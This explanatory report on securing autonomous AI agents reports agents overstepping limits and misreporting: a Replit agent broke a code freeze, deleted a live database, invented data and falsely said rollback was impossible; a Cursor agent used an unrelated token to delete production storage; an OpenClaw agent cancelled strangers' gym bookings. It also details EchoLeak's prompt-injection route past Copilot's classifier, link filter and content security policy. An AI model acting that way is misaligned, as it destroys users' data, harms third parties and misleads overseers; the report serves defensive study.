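# Security of autonomous AI agents: system architecture, guardrails and review before deployment

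## How an AI agent works and why autonomy changes the threat model

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal, without a person approving each step. A language model by itself takes in text and predicts what text should follow, so a chatbot built on one can do little more than print an answer. An agent connects the same kind of model to software that can search files, query a database, run code or send email. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes agent systems similarly: they have at least one generative AI model, plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools, and may run "with little to no human oversight". Programmers were the first to adopt agents on a large scale. Software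 engineering made up nearly half of a sample of about a million agent actions in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of customer traffic by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

A threat model describes what could go wrong in a system, who or what would cause it, and how. An ordinary program's code fixes in advance what the program will do, so attacks mostly rely on flaws in the code or stolen passwords. An agent's next action depends on text it has just read, so strangers who wrote some of that text can influence what the agent does.

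### The agent loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses software developer Simon Willison's definition: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". For example, an office worker might connect an assistant to her mailbox and type, "Answer the routine messages that came in this morning."

1. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, takes her request as the goal. It adds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools and any notes from earlier sessions.
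2. All of this goes into the context window, the text that the model receives at one time.
3. The model produces output. Here the output is a request, in a fixed format, to list the morning's messages.
4. The harness reads this request, the tool call, and runs it against the mail server with the worker's login.
5. The harness appends the result, say the full text of five emails, to the context window.
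6. The model receives the longer text and produces its next output, perhaps a call that sends a reply to the first email. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a closing message or the harness reaches its limit on the number of steps.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the choice of an action at step *t* as

*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ)

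where *f* is the model, *p* the user's request, *Tr* the record of every earlier action and its result, and *M* the agent's saved memory. The symbol ~ means that the model draws the action from a probability distribution, so the same inbox can lead to different actions on different days. Everything to the right of the bar can shift that distribution, including the wording of an email from someone the worker has never met.

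A tool call is only a request until the harness runs it, so ordinary software can still block it. A reference monitor is a small, tamper-proof component that checks every such request against a policy. Software does not enforce rules in the system prompt this way. Pirch and colleagues found that the agents they studied keep their standing guidance in text files, which steer the model's output but which later text in the context can override. A guardrail, meaning any limit on what an agent may read or do, can thus be a rule that software enforces or an instruction that the model might not follow.

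Seven parts of the system hold or move data, and each has its own weakness.

| Part | What it holds or moves in the inbox assistant | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Every email in the context window | It processes instructions and data as one text |
| Tools | Searches, replies, calendar entries | The operator of a remote tool can change its behaviour after approval |
| Memory | Preferences and summaries that persist between sessions | A false note can steer actions much later |
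| Retrieval store | Company documents that the harness searches and copies into the context | Anyone who can add a document can add text to the context |
| Credentials | Passwords and access keys for mail and calendar | Whoever steers the agent has the use of them |
| Logs | Messages, tool calls and results | They can hold sensitive text that the user never saw |
| Other agents | Tasks and answers that pass between agents | One agent may trust another's output more than it would trust a web page |

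An agent's memory is hard to defend because a bad note can affect its actions weeks after being saved. Anthropic (2026), in its reply to NIST's request, described how an attacker can plant misleading content in a document that an agent summarises during routine work. The agent saves the content as a note and acts on it long after any scan of incoming text has finished, so the action looks like normal reasoning from trusted facts. An agent can also corrupt its own memory by saving a mistaken inference and treating it as settled.

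### Indirect prompt injection

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker can take control of an AI system by planting instructions in content the system later retrieves. Earlier research on malicious prompts had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The paper named the attack indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4. It also anticipated that an assistant that reads email, has access to personal data and can send messages would give an attacker a way to deliver instructions and extract the data. Such an assistant could also forward the malicious text to new victims, as a computer worm does.

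The attack might arrive in the worker's mailbox as one message from an unknown supplier. Below a polite enquiry, the message contains a line in white text on a white background telling the assistant to forward the last ten emails from the finance department to an outside address. The worker does not see this line, but the harness copies the whole message into the context window, and the model's next output may be the tool call the attacker wanted.

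Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which input that should be treated as data becomes part of a database command. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and a careless program builds a query by pasting in a website visitor's input: `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Smith'`. If the visitor types `x' OR '1'='1` instead of a name, the condition is true for every row and the database returns every customer. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a similar example for language models, in which a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV for the screening system to approve it for interview.

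Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program fixes the query's structure in advance, with a marked slot for the name, and passes the visitor's input separately as the value for that slot. The database compares whatever the visitor types with the stored names and never interprets it as a command.

A language model has no such slot. Developers can put separators or tags around an email, but *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model processes the separators, the trusted instructions and the untrusted email as one sequence, and hostile text can imitate the trusted part. David C says that inside the model there is only ever a next token, or fragment of text, to predict. Training a model to prioritise the developer's instructions, or marking data to distinguish it, can lower the odds of a successful attack, but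 neither creates a boundary that the model cannot cross. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection.

A second difficulty is that an email often should change what the assistant does. A customer's name never needs to change the database query it goes into, so the database loses no function when the two are strictly separated. But "Please send the invoice to our new address" is both data about a customer and an instruction, and the worker may well want the assistant to act on it. Siu and colleagues make the same point with a command to delete a file, which is legitimate or an attack depending on whose instruction led to it and what task the user set. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of tasks in which the agent has to rely on what it reads along the way, and tested eight defences on it. None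 combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed, and many that had done well on older benchmarks had done so by suppressing the content that such tasks require.

David C therefore prefers the comparison to a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them on its behalf. Programmers can repair the classic kind, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a confused model can do. One of his rules, taken from an exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to the level of whichever party's information it is processing. An assistant that has just opened a stranger's email would then have no more power over the company's files than the stranger has. It also couldn't look anything up in those files to answer the email, which is a real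 loss if the stranger is a customer.

### What changes when no person approves each step

When an attacker manipulates a chatbot, it gives a bad answer that a person still has to act on. In an agent, the manipulated output is a tool call that the harness runs automatically, so the agent can read a hostile message and act on it without human involvement.

Mistakes also accumulate faster than anyone can review them. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, note that a false statement from the model can lead to a wrong tool call, whose result enters the context and misleads later steps. One of their examples is a loop that makes 10,000 unintended calls to an outside service. An inbox assistant that misreads the date of a meeting could send the wrong date to thirty people while the worker is at lunch.

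To be useful, the assistant needs access to the worker's mail, calendar, contacts and shared documents, and it reaches all of them under one identity. An attacker who can steer the assistant therefore does not have to break into each system separately. If the attacker makes it send an email, the mail server records a message from the worker's own account with a valid login.

Users usually don't see the intermediate steps either. Pirch and colleagues point out that the full record of a task contains tool calls, tool results and reasoning, but what the user sees depends on the channel and its settings. A summary such as "I answered four messages" may leave out a fifth.

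In Anthropic's usage study, new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The median stretch of uninterrupted work was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. In the company's wider customer traffic, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made both classifications from partial information, and because the total number of actions is very large, even 0.8% is a lot of actions.

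Step-by-step approval can be a weak safeguard. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. People stop reading after dozens of harmless prompts, which Anthropic calls consent fatigue. The experiment's alternative was a classifier, a second model that reviews each tool call before it runs, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. By the company's figures, it would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Autonomy therefore removes a check that caught about one in seven dangerous commands in this experiment. People also supervise agents by interrupting them. In the usage study, experienced users approved less but interrupted in about 9% of turns,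 compared with 5% for newcomers.

### Three sources of harm

Indirect prompt injection needs an outside attacker. Agents can do damage without one, and the remedies differ. (Government guidance on agents from the Five Eyes countries uses a finer division, into five categories of risk.)

An agent may pursue its task by means that nobody wanted. Anthropic describes an agent without email access that finds it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Another, barred from the personnel system, works out employees' salaries by combining budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. Each agent stays within its permissions and serves the user's stated goal. Filters against prompt injection don't help because there is no malicious text to find. Standard security guidance also gives little help, because it focuses on attackers. Anthropic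 observed that all seven sample incidents in NIST's guide to incident response begin with one.

Faulty configuration is a more familiar risk. An administrator who connects the inbox assistant to every mailbox in the company, because that setting was quicker than choosing one, creates a danger even without an attacker or odd reasoning by the agent. Such errors are easy to make with agents. Pirch and colleagues tested four popular open-source agents and found that several protections failed against attackers of modest ability, and that running the agents securely required detailed knowledge of the system and careful setup. In all four, the component that controlled file access had the same privileges as the one that processed incoming text, so an attacker who subverted the text-processing component could bypass the file access controls.

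The three often combine. An injected instruction does more harm when the configuration is loose, and an agent that is good at finding unplanned routes to a goal will also find them when it is following an attacker's instructions.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists classify damage by whether the owner of the data loses confidentiality, integrity or availability. NIST's glossary entry for *information security* takes its definitions of these terms from US law. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. Availability means timely and reliable access to it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, already listed unauthorised release, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of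 use.

The inbox assistant can cause all three. If it forwards the finance emails to the supposed supplier, it breaches confidentiality; security engineers call such a transfer of data to someone not entitled to it exfiltration. If it changes a bank account number in a reply to a customer, or saves a false note about who may approve payments, integrity suffers. Availability can fail through a plain misunderstanding. Anthropic imagines a user who tells an agent to delete the past month's emails and everything from one particular sender. She means the messages that meet both conditions. The agent deletes everything that meets either, and a month of correspondence is gone. (By NIST's wording this is a loss of integrity too, since the definition covers destruction.)

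Anthropic doubts that the scheme fully covers agents. It argues that confidentiality in the technical sense is intact in the salary case, because the agent had permission to read every document it used. This argument treats confidentiality as a matter of access alone. NIST's definition also includes disclosure, and an agent discloses a colleague's salary when it reports the figure to someone with no right to know, however it arrived at it. In its request for information, NIST also counts the behaviour of uncompromised models as a possible threat to all three properties. Anthropic's case is stronger for actions such as the calendar message, which can have unwelcome results even if no data leaks, changes or disappears.

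### Least privilege and the question for the cases

Saltzer and Schroeder also gave the classic statement of least privilege: every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone has misused a privilege.

For the inbox assistant, least privilege might mean reading one folder, replying only to the sender of a message, and being unable to forward or delete. The white-on-white instruction then fails even if the model tries to follow it, because the assistant has no tool to carry it out. However, the attacker is also a sender, so a reply can still give him anything the assistant is able to read. The folder therefore has to exclude the finance emails as well. Restricting access can also make an agent less useful.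 Anthropic notes that a designer can tightly restrict an agent built for a single workflow, whereas one that must handle any request needs broad access. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement among those who answered NIST that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

How they need adapting depends on where protection should be placed. A model-level defence uses training, prompting or filtering to make the model, or a second model, recognise and refuse malicious instructions. An architectural control is a limit that ordinary software enforces outside the model, whatever the model outputs. Anthropic, which sells models and might be expected to stress their good behaviour, told NIST that the harness and the execution environment determine what an agent can do when something goes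 wrong. A successful injection does little harm in a sealed environment with few tools, but it can be disastrous when the model has broad file access and a store of passwords.

The best evidence on the other side also comes from Anthropic. Willison reports that an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 720 injection attempts against three recent Claude models running with the classifier, using 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None succeeded, and in August 2026 Anthropic made that mode the default on most Claude Code plans. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He described an attack that he did not expect the classifier to stop, in which a software package's ordinary-looking test instructions include fetching a second package that steals data. He therefore looked for productive ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Architectural controls have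 drawbacks too. In tests by Wang and colleagues, some defences that police an agent's actions increased the computing needed by up to threefold, or refused so readily that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

The incidents, experiments and designs in the following sections allow a fairly concrete test of how much protection must come from outside the model. For each one, we can ask whether a better-behaved model would have prevented the harm, whether a limit in ordinary software would have held however the model behaved, and how much useful work that limit would have ruled out.

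## EchoLeak: an office assistant that could be made to leak company data

Researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could extract a company's private data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, by emailing one employee. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2025-32711. Copilot could leak data this way even though it had no way to send email on its own in early 2025, according to Reddy and Gujral's case study *EchoLeak* (2025).

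Copilot answers a question by searching the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, and copying relevant passages into the model's context window, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but its search can also return emails sent by outsiders. Copilot was barely an agent here, since it only searched and wrote answers, but those two functions were enough for the attack.

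Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, said in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) that his team spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. Aim contacted Microsoft after finding the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May, and had fixed the flaw before Aim published its findings on 11 June. Gruss considered five months very long for a fix like this and attributed part of the delay to the novelty of the flaw.

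### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Microsoft had placed controls at several points along the route. Ravia's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025), the discoverers' account, explains how they got past each one.

The email first had to get past a classifier, a model that Microsoft had trained to detect injected instructions before they reached Copilot's main model. The researchers worded their instructions as though they were meant for the recipient and didn't mention AI or Copilot, and the classifier let the email through. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples. More examples would probably help, but ordinary office email also contains many requests, which can be hard to tell apart from injected instructions worded this way.

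Copilot's search then had to select the email. Such searches usually match passages to a question by topic, so a short message comes up for only a few questions. The researchers therefore sent a long message whose passages each appeared to cover a different everyday subject, such as staff onboarding or leave. A question about any of those subjects could bring the attacker's text into the context window. The attack is called "zero-click" because the worker did not have to open the email or click anything, although she did have to ask Copilot a question.

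Copilot retrieved the stranger's email together with private material, and no control separated the two. Ravia uses the term "LLM scope violation" for what happened next, when instructions from outside the organisation made the model use data from inside it without the user's consent. This is the confused deputy problem again, because Copilot could read files that the sender could not.

The instructions led the model to write a web address on the attacker's server, with the most sensitive information in the context added to the end. Any program that requested this address would send the information to the server. Microsoft had tried to prevent such leaks by removing links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. But Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a markup language with several ways of writing a link. Microsoft's software removed links written the usual way but missed those with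 the address on a separate line, like a footnote.

The worker would still have to click a link, so the researchers used an image, which a browser loads automatically. The page's content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load content, blocked direct requests to the attacker's server. But it allowed requests to several Microsoft services, and one of them, part of Teams, would fetch any address it received. The browser requested the image from Teams, and Teams requested it from the attacker's server, which completed the leak. The researchers had found a similar route through SharePoint, but there the worker had to accept an invitation first.

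Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, which might have alerted the worker. The researchers added a line to the email telling the recipient not to refer to it, giving compliance as the reason, and Copilot left the email out of its sources. Reddy and Gujral say the worker would have noticed at most a broken link or image.

### Harm and repair

There is no evidence that anyone used EchoLeak against a real company. Microsoft told Goldman that it had dealt with the issue before it affected customers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none" in the vulnerability record, which the public database GCVE (2025) republishes. However, Ravia knew of no administrator setting or user behaviour that would have prevented the attack.

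The same record contains two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft's score is higher because it judged that the flaw reached beyond the component containing it and had a small effect on data integrity as well as a large one on confidentiality.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Its statement to Goldman gave no technical detail. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips footnote-style links and embedded images from outside content, and that the patches reportedly added options to stop Copilot using outside messages in some contexts. Stripping the links removes the attacker's address before it reaches the model. Excluding outside messages gives more protection because it keeps all of the attacker's text from the model. These accounts don't cover what Microsoft did about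 the classifier or the Teams service.

EchoLeak got past the classifier, a model-level defence, and also past the link filter and the content security policy, which were ordinary software. This complicates the view that software outside the model protects data best. Microsoft (2025), describing its defences a month after the disclosure, distinguished probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which can guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Such a guarantee covers only the routes that the programmers thought of. Still, a programmer can find and correct a missing link format, whereas nobody can list every way of phrasing a request.

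Correcting these errors one by one has not made Copilot secure. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw, fixed in July 2024, that leaked inbox data through a clickable link. In 2026 the security firm Varonis demonstrated SearchLeak, a one-click attack that bypassed the content security policy through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, according to TechRadar. In December 2026 Aim's former research team, now Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. Microsoft had patched them between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real attacks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the team's verdict that "too little progress has been made".

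### LLMail-Inject and the limits of filtering

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that overlapped with the EchoLeak repair and gives some idea of how much a better filter would have helped. In two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants attacked a simulated email assistant. They made 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 distinct attack prompts.

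Each submission was an email to the assistant's user. The simulated user then made a fixed request, such as a summary of recent messages, and the model received the emails and a tool for sending mail. An attack succeeded only if the search retrieved the email, the defences did not flag it, and the model called the mail tool with the right recipient and text. At the hardest level, the text had to include a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox. Participants could not see the model's output, but they knew how each defence worked, were told which conditions they had met, and could try again without penalty.

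The contest used four main defences, separately and together, all of them model-level:

- Spotlighting marks outside text, for example with a symbol between words, and instructs the model not to obey anything marked that way.
- Prompt Shield is a Microsoft text classifier that detects injections.
- TaskTracker compares the model's internal activity before and after it processes the emails, looking for signs that its task has changed.
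- The LLM judge is a language model prompted to flag injections.

In the first phase, fewer than 1% of submissions met every condition. Disguising an attack seemed to weaken it. The model called the mail tool for about 19% of the emails the defences flagged, but for 4% of those they missed.

A low success rate per email is not very reassuring, because an attacker can send many emails and needs only one to succeed. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also counted how many of the teams that attempted a task eventually solved it. The table gives this figure for the profit-forecast task with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The figures for attempts are averages over all four levels of the first phase, and those for false alarms come from a test on 1,000 real emails from the archive of the energy company Enron.

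| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded | Average attempts before first success | Ordinary emails wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60% | 89 | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not reported | Does not flag emails |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 4.0% to 5.7%, by version |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 5.0% |
| All together | 17% | Not reported | 10% |

When the researchers reran the LLM judge on the first-phase emails that had triggered the mail tool, it detected 99.4% of them. But most of those emails were written to beat other defences or tasks, and almost a third of the teams that took on the judge in the profit-forecast task got through. In the second phase, which had stronger defences but only the two simpler tasks, no team beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini. The combination's false alarms are a serious drawback, though. The paper considers a 10% rate, at which an office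 worker would lose one legitimate email in ten, too high for deployment without further calibration.

After the contest, the researchers replayed the attacks on other models and counted every unauthorised call to the mail tool as a success. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 22.8% against GPT-5 with high reasoning. They succeeded 32% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with less than 5% for attacks in older benchmarks built from fixed templates. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on techniques from successful entries. Of these, 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini (18%) and 10 against GPT-5.2 (2%).

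The 2% is good evidence that models can become much harder to trick. It is not an upper limit on the risk, because nobody revised those 500 attacks in response to failures. (A later section covers defences under attackers who do revise.)

None of the contest's defences restricted where the assistant could send mail. Every entry had to make the assistant write to the same address, so a mail tool that only allowed recipients on an approved list without that address would have stopped all the attacks, whatever their wording. But the assistant could not have written to a new customer until someone added the customer to the list.

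### Controlling the ways out

An allow list names the destinations a program may contact and blocks the rest. EchoLeak bypassed Copilot's allow list because a listed service would fetch unlisted addresses. The list had more than two dozen entries, many of them wildcards covering every site under a domain such as Teams or SharePoint. Reddy and Gujral recommend listing only the sites an application needs, with no wildcards, and sending permitted requests through an internal proxy with its own limits. Someone has to check what each approved service will do with an address that an attacker has written.

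Developers can also stop displaying links and images from the model's output. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon did this with links in its Q assistant after a similar flaw. The rule is simple to enforce, but users lose clickable sources. Microsoft took a narrower approach. It blocked leaks through images after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported one, and then blocked certain untrusted links.

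Controls in the worker's browser do not help when the request starts outside it. ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, used a crafted email to make the agent search a Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the request came from the service's side, so the leak could be missing from the records of the user's browser and the company's own devices. The customer then depends on the provider's outbound controls, which can also fail. AIAIAI.FYI reports that in ReLeak, a documented block on outbound traffic from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) failed.

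Another approach is to keep outside content away from sensitive retrieval. Reddy and Gujral suggest sorting sources by trust and drawing each answer from a single tier, with outside messages included only when the user asks for them. They argue that EchoLeak would fail if Copilot never used strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. But a question such as "Is the supplier's new quote within our budget?" requires both an outside email and an internal file. In their table of defences, however, Reddy and Gujral predict that an internal-only default would not stop a zero-click leak, while a strict content security policy would. They did not test either prediction experimentally.

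The danger comes from combining private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". A later section examines a rule against combining them. Some designs instead label data by origin and check the labels before any data leaves. It is simpler to have a person approve whatever is sent out. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft a message, but the worker has to send it. Approval works better for one email the worker was going to read anyway than for a long series of permission prompts.

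Data may still leak through narrow channels after the obvious ones are closed. Microsoft notes that if an attacker can observe whether an agent called a tool, the call can reveal one bit of information. Microsoft recommends several layers of defence in *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, but acknowledges that they add complexity, delay and false alarms.

### A confidential label that did not hold

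A company can also limit a leak by keeping its most sensitive files out of the assistant's reach. In 2025, Microsoft recommended doing this with sensitivity labels and a data loss prevention policy that bars software from processing files with a given label. Microsoft presented such fine-grained access controls as a deterministic defence.

In early 2026 the policy failed for some emails. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that customers first raised the problem on 21 January. In a service notice dated 3 February, Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. Other folders did not appear to be affected. A fix was reaching customers by 10 February. In the site's own test of the repaired version, Copilot replied that it had found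 a message on the topic but could not disclose its contents because of the label.

Microsoft confirmed the fault, but a spokesperson told ITPro, for *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, that it gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see. In a fuller statement carried by GMX, the company said that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact", although Copilot should have excluded the protected content. This is a fair defence on access, since the drafts and sent messages belonged to the person asking. But customers had set the policy to keep that text away from Copilot whoever was asking. EchoLeak is a good reason to do so, because once a confidential email is in the context window, an attacker can use an injected instruction to try to send it out. None of these reports describes anyone exploiting the fault in that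 way.

The error was in ordinary code and involved no malicious instructions, so better resistance to such instructions would have made no difference. A label is only a tag on a file, and it protects the file only when a program reads the tag and withholds the file. Every program that can reach the file has to do this, in every folder. Office365ITPros remarks that Sent Items looks like an easy case to test, since confidential messages naturally end up there.

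Labels can also leave gaps when the software works as documented. According to Microsoft documentation quoted in CX Today's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*, content excluded from Copilot in certain Office apps "remains available" to it elsewhere, for example in Teams and Copilot Chat. An administrator who tests a label successfully in Word could easily conclude that Copilot can't reach the file anywhere. If a reference monitor checked all of Copilot's retrieval at a single point, protection would no longer depend on each app and folder. For SharePoint, Office365ITPros recommends supplementing the policy with Restricted Content Discovery, a setting that hides whole sites from Copilot.

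## Production data deleted by coding agents

Coding agents have destroyed data several times without any attacker involved. A coding agent writes and runs software and often manages the servers that host it, so it usually has a command line and working passwords. In the best-known case, in July 2025, an agent from Replit, whose website builds programs from plain-language requests, deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing.

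### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, was using Replit's AI agent to build an app for its members and posting about the work on X. On the eighth day, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he complained that the agent was hiding faults by inventing data and reports. On the ninth day, he found that it had deleted the database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

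Developers normally experiment on a development database and keep live data in a separate production database. SaaStr later wrote that Replit used a single database for both, which Lemkin's team had not expected. Every experiment therefore ran on the live data.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes his instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, although The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) mentions them right after a different complaint, about 4,000 records of invented people. During the freeze, some database queries came back empty, and the agent ran commands that destroyed the data. When Lemkin asked why, it answered that it had "panicked instead of thinking".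 This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model generates such an explanation afterwards, like any other answer.

The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not roll back to an earlier one. He tried anyway, and the rollback worked. The Stack (2025) pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the agent's claim if he had known what he later learned.

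According to SFist (2025), Masad wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" and offered a refund. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically. It also promised simpler restores, gave the agent the missing documentation and started work on a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. SaaStr accepted that separate databases would have prevented the loss but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. Lemkin had reported on 20 July that the agent broke another freeze within seconds.

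As of December 2026, Replit states in its documentation that its agent cannot modify the production database and can access it only through a read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure reach production when the user publishes the app, after the software has flagged any that could remove data and the user has approved them. These rules cover the production database that Replit manages, but the restriction on the agent may not protect an outside database that the app uses if the user has stored its password in the project.

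### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

The best documented loss of 2026 happened at PocketOS, which sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. Its founder, Crane, describes the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates it to 24 April. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it encountered a credential that did not match.

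The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It looked for a way to authorise the deletion and found an access token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for any operation. The agent then deleted the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds with a single request.

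The next day was a Saturday, and the rental firms had customers arriving whose bookings they could not see. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the backups survived. Crane wrote that they had disappeared with the volume, and quoted a line in Railway's documentation stating that wiping a volume deletes its backups. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied for Railway that the backups only looked unavailable and that the company also keeps off-site copies for disasters. The outcome favours Railway, since it recovered the data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

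Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about how much access Railway's tokens give. Crane said that every token had full power. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that the easiest path through Railway's menus produced a token with more access than the work required. Both could be partly right, because these limits mainly restrict where a token works. A token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete production storage.

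Accounts of the response are harder to reconcile. Crane wrote in his first post that he alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes and that 30 hours later the company still could not say whether recovery was possible. He later said that Cooper had stepped in as soon as he found out and restored the data within 30 minutes. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) includes a statement in which Cooper gives the same figure, counted from when he and Crane connected.

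### Why a written instruction is not a permission

The PocketOS agent also had rules, and in its written explanation it quoted one against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, and the request to Railway was not a git command, so the rule as quoted covered the deletion only if the model extended it to similar cases. Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

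Railway's server never saw those rules. It checked that the token was valid and ran the request, as it would have for any script. A permission works at this point, where the software that holds the data decides whether to act. Lemkin's freeze could have been a permission if the agent had used a database account without the right to write. In PostgreSQL, a common database system, an administrator can withdraw that right with one command:

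`REVOKE INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, TRUNCATE ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public FROM agent;`

The database then rejects these operations on existing tables, whatever the model outputs, as long as the account does not have the same rights through another route and does not own the tables. An owner can still delete entire tables.

Better models should make such accidents rarer, since a model that stopped to ask would have prevented both losses. Crane stressed, however, that he was already paying for Anthropic's flagship model. In July 2026 its successor, Claude Opus 5, mistook a live database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov's *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (2026). Earlier that year Anthropic's Claude Code deleted the servers and backups of the education site DataTalks.Club during a migration, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally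 Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), a machine-written summary. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Cyera, which sells data security products, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Nobody knows how many agent sessions ended without damage, so such counts cannot show whether newer models are safer.

### A place on a gym's waiting list

In August 2026 Australian media reported a smaller loss that affected someone other than the agent's user. A man named Andrew had asked an agent running on OpenClaw software to book gym classes. According to Android Authority, he was fourth on one waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent found that it could cancel other people's places, tested this on the first person in the queue, and told Andrew that he was now third. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) reports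 that when he asked the agent to undo the change, it replied that it could not add the person back.

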